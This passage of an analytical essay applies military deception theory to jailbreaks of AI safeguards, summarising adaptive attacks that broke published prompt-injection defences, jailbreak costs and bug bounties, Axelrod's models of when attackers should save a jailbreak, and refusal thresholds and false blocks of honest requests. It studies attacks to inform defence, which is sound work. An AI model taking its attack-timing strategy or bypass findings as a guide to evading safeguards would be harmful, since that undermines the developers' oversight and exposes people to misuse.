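The most thorough test of attackers who learn from feedback is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team largely from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team attacked 12 published defences. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested with a fixed list of old attacks or with general-purpose attack programs that weren't tailored to the defence.

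Nasr and colleagues used attacks that run in a loop. A program proposes inputs, scores each one, and uses the best to produce the next batch. They ran versions based on reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and the model's gradients, and also held a competition with over 500 human attackers.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of earlier, fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
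| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| | RPO | – | 96 to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | – | 100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | – | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | – | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | MELON | – | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knows the design |
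| | Data Sentinel | – | Bypassed in every case |

Most of these defences are meant to stop prompt injection. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, and both failed almost completely. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

The jump from 1% to 95% can't be credited to feedback alone, because the adaptive attacks were also newer than the fixed ones and used far more computation. MELON allows a cleaner comparison of two of the military conditions. It relies on a hidden test that attackers are assumed not to know about. Attackers who didn't know about it still succeeded 76% of the time by searching repeatedly, and full knowledge added 19 percentage points. For this one defence, secrecy about the design helped somewhat but did not stop attackers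 who could keep trying.

The attackers of the separate detectors also had better feedback than most users get, because the program received each detector's confidence score. Human competitors had limited information and no such feedback, yet they broke every scenario in a selected group, while the search program broke 69%. The comparison favors the humans, though, because it sets the combined efforts of hundreds of people against one program.

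Tests of newer commercial models support the same conclusion. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) applied four families of automated attack to 7,826 harmful requests and had three other models vote on each apparent success. Fixed disguises had become almost useless. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts.

Anthropic let its own automated attacker undo its failures, which no general has been able to do. The attacker had 400 turns for each cybersecurity task, and whenever a safeguard blocked it, it could rewind the conversation and continue as if the failure had never happened. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, it succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and 56.6% against the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic notes that most of the tasks were simple, and that it had seen no success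 on more realistic ones in its production system. The tenfold difference suggests that strong safeguards can remove much of the advantage an attacker gets from feedback, even when its failures leave no trace.

Feedback doesn't help against every model. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco, which sells security products, compared single-message attacks with attacks over several turns on 15 commercial models. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and by more than 54 percentage points for two other models, but it fell for three Amazon models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because a longer conversation also gives an attacker time to condition the model or build momentum.

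### What repeated tries are worth

Armies seldom get a second chance to deceive the same enemy about the same operation, so each attempt has to be good. A jailbreaker can succeed with much worse attempts. Suppose each independent try works with probability *p*. The chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. At the same *p*, an attacker needs 240 tries to match the 91% success rate that Whaley recorded for single deceptions. A high overall success rate for jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that they deceive well, because repeated tries alone could produce it.

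The developer can reduce either number, and can also penalize failed tries. Suppose the developer closes the account with probability *q* after each failed try. The attacker's run then ends in either success or closure, and the chance that success comes first is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*), even if the developer sets no limit on tries.

| Situation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 300 tries, each with a 1% chance | 95% |
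| 30 tries, each with a 1% chance | 26% |
| 300 tries, each with a 0.1% chance | 26% |
| No limit on tries at 1%, but each failure has a 5% chance of closing the account | 17% |
| The same, for an attacker with 17 accounts | 96% |

Closing accounts cuts the attacker's chances sharply, but only if replacements are hard to get.

Restricting feedback can matter even more. Suppose an attacker must get three separate choices right, each with ten options. If the reply shows only whether the whole attack worked, the attacker has 1,000 combinations to search, and ten tries have a 1% chance of finding the right one. If each reply also shows which choices were right, the attacker can test all three at once, and ten tries are always enough. A developer that uses several safeguards therefore reveals less if the attacker can't tell which one stopped a request.

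Real tries are not independent, so these percentages are only a guide. Some requests may be much better protected than others. If half of them have a 2% chance of success per try and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but 300 tries at a randomly chosen request have only about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeating an attempt that a safeguard reliably catches also gains nothing. But an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next try, which is why the adaptive programs do so much better than a fixed list, though the developer may learn from the same failures.

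### Who has the initiative?

Daniel and colleagues found that the most elaborate deceptions usually came from the side with the initiative. An attacker that can choose when to act has time to prepare a story, while the defender must respond whether or not it is ready. From 1939 to the middle of 1942 the British were mostly on the defensive, and most of their deceptions were camouflage and dummy targets meant to draw German weapons away from real targets. Germany's ability to deceive later declined as it ran short of time, resources and information.

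A jailbreaker gets the same advantage by moving second. The developer has to release a system with its safeguards already in place. Jailbreakers can then study it for as long as they like and attack when they are ready, and they need to find only one weakness.

But the developer can respond to an attack with corrections that reach every user at once. Wartime intelligence staffs also learned from being fooled, but they had to change the habits of many people. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These were OpenAI's own tests, and the experience of Nasr and colleagues suggests waiting to see how a defence performs against people who have had time to study it.

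OpenAI has also improved how its safeguards use context from different conversations, and it treats accounts more cautiously if it considers them higher risk. A failed attempt can therefore make the next one harder, contrary to the assumption that deceivers lose little when the target ignores them.

None of this applies to open-weight models. The developer can't repair a weakness in copies that run on other people's computers, so the attacker keeps the initiative permanently.

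### How long does it take to find a universal jailbreak?

The best combined measure of these advantages is the effort skilled people need to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, AISI had found one in every system it had tested, but two tests of protection against biological misuse, on systems released six months apart, took very different amounts of work. The first was the 10-minute attack with a public method, and for the second AISI's experts had to develop a new method. AISI published a newer figure, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in spring 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks.

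Other testers have instead measured how much money an attack costs or how many hours attackers spend without success. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic's results from a bug bounty, in which the company invites outsiders to break its safeguards.

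| System | Kind of misuse | Tester | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024–25 | Biological | AISI | 10 minutes of expert time |
| Unnamed system, six months newer | Biological | AISI | Over 7 hours of expert time |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | AISI | 6 hours |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | Chemical, biological or cyber | FAR.AI | Under $300 each |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Chemical, biological or cyber | FAR.AI | None found below an estimated $14,000 |
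| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Not specified | Bug bounty | None in over 1,000 hours |

The fortyfold increase between AISI's first two tests shows that defenders can make attacks take much more effort. The six hours for GPT-5.5 may still be an improvement on earlier safeguards in the cyber domain, because AISI has often found jailbreaking much easier outside biology. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the test, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

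Hours of human labour may also become a poorer measure as the search for jailbreaks becomes automated. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

If each hour of work in the bug bounty had an independent 0.3% chance of producing a universal jailbreak, the formula for repeated tries gives a 95% chance of at least one in 1,000 hours. Finding none suggests that the hourly chance for those testers was below about 0.3%, or fewer than one success per 300 hours on average. AISI's specialists might have done better, and hours spent on the same failed idea count for less than the calculation assumes.

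Outsiders have also disputed the clean record. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker announced a jailbreak, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes are hard to settle partly because people use "jailbreak" for anything from one forbidden answer to a method that works across a whole domain. In September 2026, Anthropic said more narrowly that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1.

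FAR.AI's results also point to an advantage that Daniel and colleagues had no reason to consider. The Allies had to deceive the German high command, however sceptical it was, whereas a jailbreaker can look for an easier target. In July 2026, jailbreaking the best-protected of four leading models cost more than a hundred times as much as jailbreaking the worst-protected. The easier target is not necessarily a much less capable model. AISI found almost no relation between models' capability and their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would mean that capability fully predicted resistance), and attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort each developer puts into its defences.

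## Would attackers save their best jailbreaks for high stakes?

A jailbreaker loses little when an attempt fails, but a method that works may be hard to replace, and the developer may block it soon after someone uses it. An attacker who has such a method must decide whether today's request is worth the risk of losing it.

Robert Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) analyses the same decision for governments. A government can surprise an enemy with double agents, cracked codes, spies or new weapons, but using them risks revealing them. According to one story, Britain let the Germans bomb Coventry in 1940 to avoid revealing that it was reading their ciphers, although Axelrod notes that historians dispute this. He concludes that it can be better to hold a resource back for a more important occasion, even if keeping it is expensive, and the CIA's 1981 paper on deception maxims restates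 this conclusion.

Applying the theory of military deception to jailbreaks is an inference. The theory predicts that attackers will save a jailbreak for their most important requests if it is likely to stop working once used, and will use durable jailbreaks freely. The prediction fails if attackers with serious aims routinely use fragile jailbreaks on trivial requests.

### Axelrod's rule

Axelrod illustrates the problem with a die. On each roll, the player can pass and pay the number rolled in dollars, or play, win twice that number and end the game. Playing on the first roll wins $7 on average. The best policy is to wait for a three or higher, which wins (2 × (3 + 4 + 5 + 6) − (1 + 2)) / 4 = $8.25 on average, after subtracting the payments. Waiting for a six loses $3 on average, because the player pays too much before one comes up.

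In the general model, each opportunity has stakes *x*, with probability density *f*(*x*). The owner knows the current stakes and how common different future stakes are, but can't influence them. Using the resource gains *Ex*, and passing loses *x*. The loss makes sense for a double agent, who must hand over some true information to stay credible. *Q* is the chance that the resource survives being used, and *D* is the chance that the game ends before the next opportunity. Axelrod shows that the best policy is to use the resource whenever *x* is at least some threshold *t*.

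To find the threshold, let *p*(*t*) be the chance that the stakes reach *t*. Let *A*(*t*) be the integral of *x f*(*x*) above *t*, and *B*(*t*) the same integral below *t*. The owner expects to gain *EA*(*t*) − *B*(*t*) at the next opportunity. The resource then survives with probability 1 − (1 − *Q*)*p*(*t*), and the game continues with probability 1 − *D*. The value of holding the resource is therefore

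*V*(*t*) = *EA*(*t*) − *B*(*t*) + (1 − *D*)[1 − (1 − *Q*)*p*(*t*)]*V*(*t*),

which rearranges to

*V*(*t*) = [*EA*(*t*) − *B*(*t*)] / [*D* + (1 − *D*)(1 − *Q*)*p*(*t*)].

Suppose that the stakes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that small stakes are common and large ones rare. Then *p*(*t*) = *e*^−*t*, *A*(*t*) = (1 + *t*)*e*^−*t* and *B*(*t*) = 1 − *A*(*t*). With *E* = 3, *D* = 0.05 and *Q* = 0.2, the formula becomes

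*V*(*t*) = [4(1 + *t*)*e*^−*t* − 1] / [0.05 + 0.76*e*^−*t*].

Using the resource at the first opportunity, whatever the stakes, gives a value of 3 / 0.81 = 3.7. Waiting until the stakes reach the best threshold, about 1.13, raises the value to 5.9. At that threshold, the owner is indifferent between using the resource and waiting, because using it improves the immediate result by 4 × 1.13 = 4.5 and reduces expected future value by 0.76 × 5.9 = 4.5.

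If *Q* rises to 0.9, the best threshold falls to 0.58 and the value rises to 24.6. A more durable resource is therefore worth more, and its owner should be willing to use it at lower stakes.

### Sixteen months without Window

The British faced this decision with Window, bundles of metallised paper strips that bombers dropped to fill German radar screens with false echoes. In April 1942 the Chiefs of Staff approved it, then withdrew approval when the scientific adviser Lord Cherwell pointed out that if the Germans copied it, it would blind the radar in British night fighters. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* notes that the Germans had already considered the idea and held back for the same reason.

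Window became common gossip in the Royal Air Force, and in October 1942 an intelligence report called it "certain" that the Germans understood the principle. The British still delayed using Window, partly to protect the invasion of Sicily. Between 1 April and 14 July 1943 they lost 858 bombers, while the Germans lost about 27. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, estimated that Window could have saved about 230 of the British aircraft and 16 of the German ones. Counting only aircraft, German copying would have cancelled about 7% of the British gain.

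Bomber Command first dropped Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, about sixteen months after the original approval, and lost only 12 of 791 bombers. The Germans adapted quickly, and some night fighters stopped relying on radar and looked for bombers against the light of the fires and searchlights. On 31 August, 47 of the 622 aircraft sent to Berlin did not return. Yet stragglers outside Window's cover suffered most on that raid, according to the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, so the foil still gave some protection after the Germans had seen it.

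The loss rate was 4.1% over the 33 major attacks on Germany from late July to mid-November, down from 4.7% in the preceding campaign against the Ruhr. This drop understates Window's effect if losses would otherwise have risen, as British planners expected. But many of the later targets had weaker gun defences than the Ruhr, which may also have reduced losses.

In the model's terms, Window had a high *Q*, and heavy losses made the stakes high on most nights. Both were reasons to use it early. The model leaves out the planners' main fear, which was that the enemy would copy it. Jailbreakers have less reason to fear copying, because they have no safeguard of their own for a rival to attack. Copying hurts them only if it leads the developer to block the method sooner.

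### Methods that expire unused

Axelrod's original model leaves out the risk that a developer will fix a weakness before the attacker has used it, which matters greatly for software. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) therefore separates two probabilities. "Stealth", *S* (Axelrod's *Q*), is the chance that a method will still work in the next period if its owner uses it now. "Persistence", *P*, is the chance that it will still work if its owner does not use it.

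They also drop the cost of passing and add a discount factor *w* for gains that come later. If *G*(*T*) is the average gain when the stakes reach the threshold *T*, and *p*(*T*) the chance that they do, the value is

*V* = *p*(*T*)*G*(*T*) / [1 − *wP* + *p*(*T*)*w*(*P* − *S*)].

Higher persistence favors waiting for higher stakes, while higher stealth favors using the method sooner. Axelrod and Iliev again use a die roll for the stakes, with *w* = 0.9. When stealth is half of persistence, the owner should use the method on any roll if persistence is 0.1, but should wait for a four or higher if persistence is 1, meaning the method never expires unused. With persistence fixed at 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.7 lowers the best threshold from three to one.

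Fast patching can therefore encourage or discourage hoarding. Attackers have a reason to wait if the developer blocks only the methods it sees in use, but a reason to hurry if it also finds weaknesses by itself or often replaces the whole model.

The table shows the size of this effect when the earlier example includes both changes. It keeps stakes exponential, with *E* = 3 and *D* = 0.05. The last three rows assume that storing a jailbreak costs nothing.

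| Resource | Survives use | Survives unused | Best threshold | Opportunities used | Value | Value if used at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile, costly to hold | 20% | 100% | 1.13 | 32% | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Fragile, free to hold | 20% | 100% | 2.02 | 13% | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Durable, free to hold | 90% | 100% | 0.83 | 44% | 26.2 | 20.7 |
| Fragile, free to hold, often expires | 20% | 50% | 0.37 | 69% | 3.9 | 3.7 |

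An attacker who can store a fragile jailbreak safely should use it on only about one in eight opportunities. If half of all unused jailbreaks expire between one opportunity and the next, the attacker gains almost nothing by waiting.

Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to four cases. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four previously unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have fixed. It also stayed hidden for 17 months, so its makers had good reason to use it early. By contrast, China had reason to wait before halting rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan in 2010. It could have kept that threat for years, and importers began to invest in other suppliers once China used it. Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too soon.

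These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. Axelrod and Iliev estimated stealth, persistence and stakes after they knew what had happened, and they treated the case that didn't fit as a mistake by China. The model describes what a rational owner should do, so any case that doesn't fit could be explained as the owner's mistake.

### How long does a jailbreak last?

Axelrod and Iliev cite measurements for ordinary software flaws. Attacks that exploited unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average. Over three years, others independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5% of the flaws found in Chrome and Firefox, which suggests a persistence close to 1.

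The evidence on jailbreaks is much thinner, and it is mixed. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a published method still broke one system, but fixed disguises have since become almost useless against Anthropic's leading models. These tests compare different systems, and none followed one jailbreak from its first use until it failed.

Persistence is probably lower for jailbreaks than for browser flaws, because retraining or replacing a model can remove a weakness the developer doesn't know about. Automated searches will also make the developer more likely to find the attacker's method independently. Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing trade in software flaws to have the same effect, because more people searching would lead to more rediscovery, which would lower persistence and encourage earlier use.

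Stealth depends on how the attacker behaves. A few private requests may leave no noticeable pattern, but heavy use can expose an operation, as it did in the espionage campaign of 2025. In the model, *Q* is fixed, but a large operation may lower it just when the stakes are high. That would weaken the case for saving a method for a single big operation.

Open-weight models are the extreme case. The developer can't repair them, so a jailbreak keeps working however often its owner uses it. This means *Q* = 1 and the best threshold is zero, so the theory predicts that attackers won't hoard jailbreaks for these models.

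### Selling, sharing or saving

Many people who find jailbreaks disclose them instead of saving them. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system guarded by its new classifiers and offered $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak to pass all eight levels of the test. Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in all. That July, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to defeat the biological and chemical safeguards of its ChatGPT agent. These sums are smaller than the highest prices for software flaws; Axelrod and Iliev cite reports of more than $100,000 for a single flaw.

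Some people who find jailbreaks sell them for bounties, but they may not be typical. A developer that buys a jailbreak normally fixes the flaw it exploits, so in the model an owner should sell only if the bounty exceeds *V*. If an average use is worth $9,000 to an attacker, one unit of value in the table is $3,000. The fragile jailbreak that is free to hold is then worth about $24,000, and the durable one about $79,000. A $25,000 bounty would be enough to buy the fragile one but not the durable one. Developers who learn about jailbreaks mainly through bounties may therefore see too few durable ones.

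Other finders publish without being paid, as the hacker who announced the disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 apparently did. The model doesn't apply to hobbyists who want credit, so their publishing isn't evidence against hoarding. Their reward comes from being first to reveal a method, not from using it when the stakes are high, and waiting gives someone else time to publish. If we treated their stakes as constant, immediate use would be optimal in Axelrod and Iliev's version of the model. That would fit the hobbyists' behaviour, but it wouldn't be evidence about spies or criminals whose stakes vary.

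The espionage campaign is more relevant, since a state-sponsored group presumably cared about some targets more than others. The group used a common pretext, security testing, rather than a rare method it had saved. But the pretext was easy to replace, so under the model, the group had no reason to save it. The group may also have had better methods that it did not use.

### What a quiet record is worth

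A developer that has seen no serious jailbreak may be safe, or an attacker may be saving one for higher stakes. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate. In the example, the owner of a fragile jailbreak that is free to hold never uses it when the stakes are below 2.02. Seeing no attack at those stakes is equally likely whether or not the jailbreak exists, so by Bayes' rule it should not change the developer's estimate of the chance that one exists. Even over ten opportunities drawn from the full range of stakes, there is about a 24% chance that the owner never uses it.

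Axelrod draws a similar lesson for governments, whose leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes become large. Past behaviour is a poor guide to an opponent that has been saving its surprises.

A bug bounty gives better evidence than a month without detected attacks, because testers are paid to reveal what they find. Testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in a thousand hours, which suggests that one is hard to find. This is weaker evidence against the possibility that someone outside the programme already has one and values it more than the reward.

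Developers may be able to test the prediction with records they already hold. After discovering a new jailbreak, a developer could search its logs for earlier uses of the same method and have reviewers who don't know the hypothesis rate how much each request would have been worth to the attacker. If attackers follow Axelrod's rule, early uses of fragile methods should involve valuable requests more often than early uses of durable methods do. The developer would have to separate real attacks from harmless requests that an attacker may have made to check that a method works. It would also need to include methods that its own staff discovered, because a sample of jailbreaks caught in heavy use would leave out the ones that attackers had saved.

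## Does suspicion protect the target?

A developer that can't tell a safe system from one whose attackers are waiting may decide to trust its users less. Intelligence services face similar pressure. In the late 1970s, critics argued that years of Soviet deception about missiles had fooled the CIA's analysts because they were not tough-minded enough. Heuer thought that being more alert to deception would often not help, and could make analysts discard evidence they should have kept.

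### How suspicion can backfire

Heuer grants that alertness sometimes helps, since an analyst who has never considered deception may notice overlooked evidence after starting to look for deception. But a general warning doesn't identify which reports are false, so the analyst often ends up trusting all of them less and relying more on prior beliefs. When the analyst then has to decide which reports to discard, the ones that contradict those beliefs look most like plants. Since most deceptions reinforce what the target already believes, these reports are likely to be the true ones.

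In an invented example, a commander thinks a landing at A is four times as likely as one at B, then receives a genuine report that points to B. Such reports name the right place 90% of the time, so a commander who trusts this one raises the estimated chance of a landing at B from 20% to 69%.

Now suppose the commander thinks there is an even chance that the report is a plant, and that a planted report would be equally likely to name A or B. The report would point to B with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 if B were the real target, and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 if A were. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 2.3, and the probability that B is the target rises only to 37%, so the commander still expects A.

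That conclusion is wrong but reasonable, given the doubt about the report. Suspecting only one of two conflicting reports is worse. Suppose a planted report pointing to A also arrives. If the commander trusts both reports equally, they cancel out and the commander's estimate of the chance of B stays at 20%. If the commander suspects only the report that contradicts expectations, the estimate falls to 6%, further from the truth than if the commander had suspected neither.

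Heuer gives several reasons this mistake is hard to avoid. Deception is a satisfying explanation because it makes accidents and blunders part of a plan, and almost any evidence can fit it. The CIA had this problem with Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector who some officers thought was a plant. In experiments, people generally keep such biases even after being told about them and asked to correct for them. Collecting more information doesn't reliably help either, because it usually makes analysts more confident but not more accurate.

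Some warning specialists valued alertness more. In the 1972 talk *Practice to deceive*, Davis, the director of the US National Indications Center, treated recognising possible deception as one of the most important parts of warning. The two views are compatible if alertness helps people who have never considered deception but does little for those who already expect it.

Extending Heuer's argument to AI is an inference. If the inference holds, a general warning about manipulation will make a safeguard refuse more requests of every kind without helping it tell hostile requests from honest ones. This prediction is wrong if such a warning reduces successful attacks and leaves refusals of honest requests unchanged.

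### Ten captured plans

Heuer's most striking evidence is the survey of ten captured plans, in which the targets believed all of the fake plans and only one of the genuine ones. Whaley names the individual cases, which are less clear-cut than these totals.

The fakes were the false map at Alam el Halfa, the Mincemeat papers, those used at Gaza in 1917 and Saint-Mihiel in 1918, and the 1945 story that the Nazis would make a last stand in the Bavarian Alps. The targets rejected genuine plans at Warsaw in 1920, in Belgium and France in 1940, and in the Soviet Union in 1941. The exception came in 1942, when the Soviets accepted a captured plan for the German summer offensive.

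Belgium and France count as two cases, but both depend on the same accident. On 10 January 1940 a German major was carrying secret orders for the invasion in the west when his pilot got lost and came down in Belgium. The major tried twice to burn the papers, but enough survived to reveal the outline of the plan. The Belgians, French and British at first suspected that the papers had been planted, but over the following weeks the Allies came to believe they were genuine. By then Hitler had changed the plan, partly because of the accident, and in May the Allies were expecting the version he had discarded.

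Even the exception is mixed, because although the captured plan helped the Soviets retreat in fairly good order in 1942, Stalin apparently still believed that Moscow was the main target.

If the targets had accepted six of the ten plans at random, the probability that all five fakes would be among the six is

C(5, 1) / C(10, 6) = 5/210, or about 2.4%.

Counting the 1940 accident as one case raises this figure to 4.8%. Counting it as one case in which the target eventually believed the papers raises the figure to 17%. The collection therefore suggests that captured documents are hard to judge, but it is weak evidence that targets prefer fakes.

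Whaley describes other cases in which suspicion did more obvious harm. In November 1941 the Germans captured a sergeant who gave them details of a British offensive in North Africa. The information was so rich that they did not believe it until the battle confirmed it.

Soviet military intelligence made a similar mistake in 1942 with Rudolf Rössler, an informant in Switzerland who had excellent sources in the German high command. After one of Rössler's reports contributed to a disastrous attack near Kharkov, the Soviets discounted his other reports for months as possible German plants, so they made little use of his information about the summer offensive. This account relies on Alexander Foote, a radio operator in the same spy network, who said he heard it from the head of the service.

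### The cost of false alarms

A target that reacts to every suspicious sign will raise false alarms, and these affect how it treats the next warning. The CIA's analysts compared battles with and without earlier false alarms.

| | Surprise | No surprise | Share with surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier false alerts (26) | 24 | 2 | 92% |
| No earlier false alerts (198) | 132 | 66 | 67% |

A difference this large would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.004 (Fisher's exact test). But the smaller group has only 26 cases, and hindsight may have influenced which cases were included in it. Historians look for earlier false alarms when they have to explain why an army was surprised, and have less reason to look for them when the army was ready.

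False alerts can arise without deception, as they did before Germany's invasion in the west in 1940. Hitler set or changed the date 18 times between September 1939 and May 1940, often because of the weather, and at least three of the abandoned dates put one or more of the victims on alert. Deceivers can also cause false alerts deliberately. Daniel and colleagues describe Plan Barclay, which protected the landing in Sicily in 1943. The British threatened to invade other places in the Mediterranean, then twice pretended to postpone these invasions. Germans later recalled being confused about both the place and the time.

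Heuer applies this to watch offices, whose only job is to look for signs of attack. Their staff tend to overestimate the chance of whatever they are watching for, so it is very difficult to persuade them that nothing is happening. But an enemy can provoke them into raising the alarm several times, so that everyone takes the next alarm less seriously. Repeated false alarms could weaken a classifier too. They don't affect it directly, but its developer may loosen it after too many complaints.

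Israel made both kinds of error in 1973. In May it mobilised some of its forces against an Egyptian attack that did not come. In October its leaders discounted the signs of a real attack because they believed that the Arab states would not attack until they had enough air power to control the skies.

The political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi studied this surprise and four others, including Pearl Harbor and the German attack on the Soviet Union. In every case, the victim had specific signs of an attack and discounted them because of a long-held assumption. Ben-Zvi concluded that such signs deserve more weight. Heuer thinks this may be good advice but points out that Ben-Zvi studied only attacks that happened. The study leaves out governments that correctly dismissed alarming signs as bluff or manoeuvres, so it can't show how many false alarms the advice would cause.

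In November 1977 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, announced he was willing to visit Jerusalem. Israeli military intelligence judged that the offer was most likely a deception to cover preparations for an attack. Sadat came that month, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979. The misjudgement may have been an overreaction to Egypt's surprise attack in 1973, but two cases can't establish that. Heuer suspects that governments often perceive deceptions that don't exist, and that historians rarely study these cases because there is no deception to write about.

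### When the deceiver only wants confusion

Suspicion may keep a target from being certain of something false but still leave it unsure what is true. Daniel and colleagues observe that misleading deceptions often become ambiguity-increasing ones this way, when the target resists or postpones the choice the deceiver wants it to make. The deceiver may still gain from the target's doubt.

The planners of Bodyguard, the scheme that protected the Normandy landings, had to stop the Germans from moving troops to the Channel coast from other fronts. They staged threats to Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. Each threat only had to be plausible enough, and serious enough if real, that the Germans could not ignore it even if they did not believe it. Some were much more convincing than others, but together they helped to keep forces in Norway and the Balkans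 that Germany needed more in France. Hitler's fixation on Norway may explain part of this effect.

Whaley's arithmetic about guessing between objectives can be turned into a simple game. The attacker chooses one of *n* credible sites, and the defender has enough troops to hold one. If the attacker chooses at random, the defender picks the right site with probability 1/*n*, so the attack succeeds with probability

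1 − 1/*n*.

The defender can keep the attacker from exceeding this figure by also choosing at random. Any other policy leaves at least one site with less protection than random choice would give it, and the attacker can target that site.

If the attacker can make the defender certain of a wrong site, the attack always succeeds. Ignoring every signal can therefore reduce the attacker's chances from 100% to 1 − 1/*n*, but no further. To do better, the defender needs true information or more troops.

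Whaley's cases show the same trend, although the real defenders did worse than random guessing would predict.

| Places threatened | Cases | Some surprise about the place | Prediction from the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 53% | 0% |
| 2 | 30 | 73% | 50% |
| 3–4 | 26 | 85% | 67–75% |
| 5–8 | 7 | 100% | 80–88% |

One explanation is that feints often mislead defenders instead of just confusing them. Another is that the 112 cases seem to leave out Whaley's contrast group of battles with neither surprise nor deception, an omission that would raise every percentage. Something other than the number of threats must also matter, because more than half of the defenders in the top row were surprised about the place even though the attacker threatened only one. The bottom row has only seven cases.

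### A safeguard can refuse

The defender in the game can't protect every site, but a safeguard nearly can, because it can refuse every request it is unsure about. Confusion therefore helps a jailbreaker only if the safeguard complies when it is unsure, or if refusals do so much harm that the developer can't allow many of them.

The rule that Rowe and Rothstein proposed for lying to suspicious users also works for refusing them. If *h* is the probability that a request is hostile, *H* the harm from helping a hostile user and *C* the cost of refusing an honest one, refusing is better when

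*h* > *C* / (*H* + *C*).

Suppose that helping a hostile user would do 99 times as much harm as refusing an honest one. The safeguard should then refuse if it estimates more than a 1% chance that the user is hostile. An attack that leaves it at even odds between an innocent explanation and a criminal one fails by a wide margin. To succeed, the attacker needs a misleading deception that raises the safeguard's estimate for the innocent explanation above 99%. For a minor request, where helping a hostile user does only a quarter as much harm as refusing an honest one, the safeguard should refuse only if it estimates more than an 80% chance that the user is hostile.

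This suggests, again by inference, that for the most dangerous requests, jailbreaks that leave a safeguard unsure should succeed much less often than jailbreaks that convince it of a false account. The gap should be smaller for milder requests. The prediction is wrong if both kinds of jailbreak work equally well on the most dangerous requests. That could happen because training makes models inclined to help when a request is unclear, and a model may not weigh the stakes as the rule requires.

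Some attackers, such as vandals or competitors, want to make a system useless. They succeed whenever confusion leads it to refuse a legitimate request, so a more suspicious safeguard makes their job easier.

### One hostile request in 10,000

Refusing when in doubt can mean refusing mostly honest requests, because hostile ones are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is hostile, and that a classifier catches 95% of hostile requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of honest ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 of the 100 hostile ones and about 5,000 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only about 2% of the blocked requests are hostile.

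The second row below shows the effect of a stricter setting, assuming the scores of honest and hostile requests follow bell curves of equal width. The third row shows a classifier that is better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

| Classifier | Hostile requests blocked, out of 100 | Honest requests blocked, out of 999,900 | Hostile share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 5,000 | 2% |
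| Same classifier, more suspicious | 99 | 29,000 | 0.3% |
| Better classifier | 95 | 500 | 16% |

The extra suspicion catches four more hostile requests and blocks about 24,000 more honest ones. That may still be worthwhile if one of the four could lead to a mass killing, but not if the worst result would be an offensive poem.

By the same calculation, a user with one blocked request is probably honest, so a developer should not close the account. Each block multiplies the odds that the user is hostile by 0.95 / 0.005 = 190, so two independent blocks raise the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 78%. But an honest user's blocks are rarely independent. A virologist who asks about viruses all day may trigger the same error repeatedly.

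### Who bears the cost of refusals

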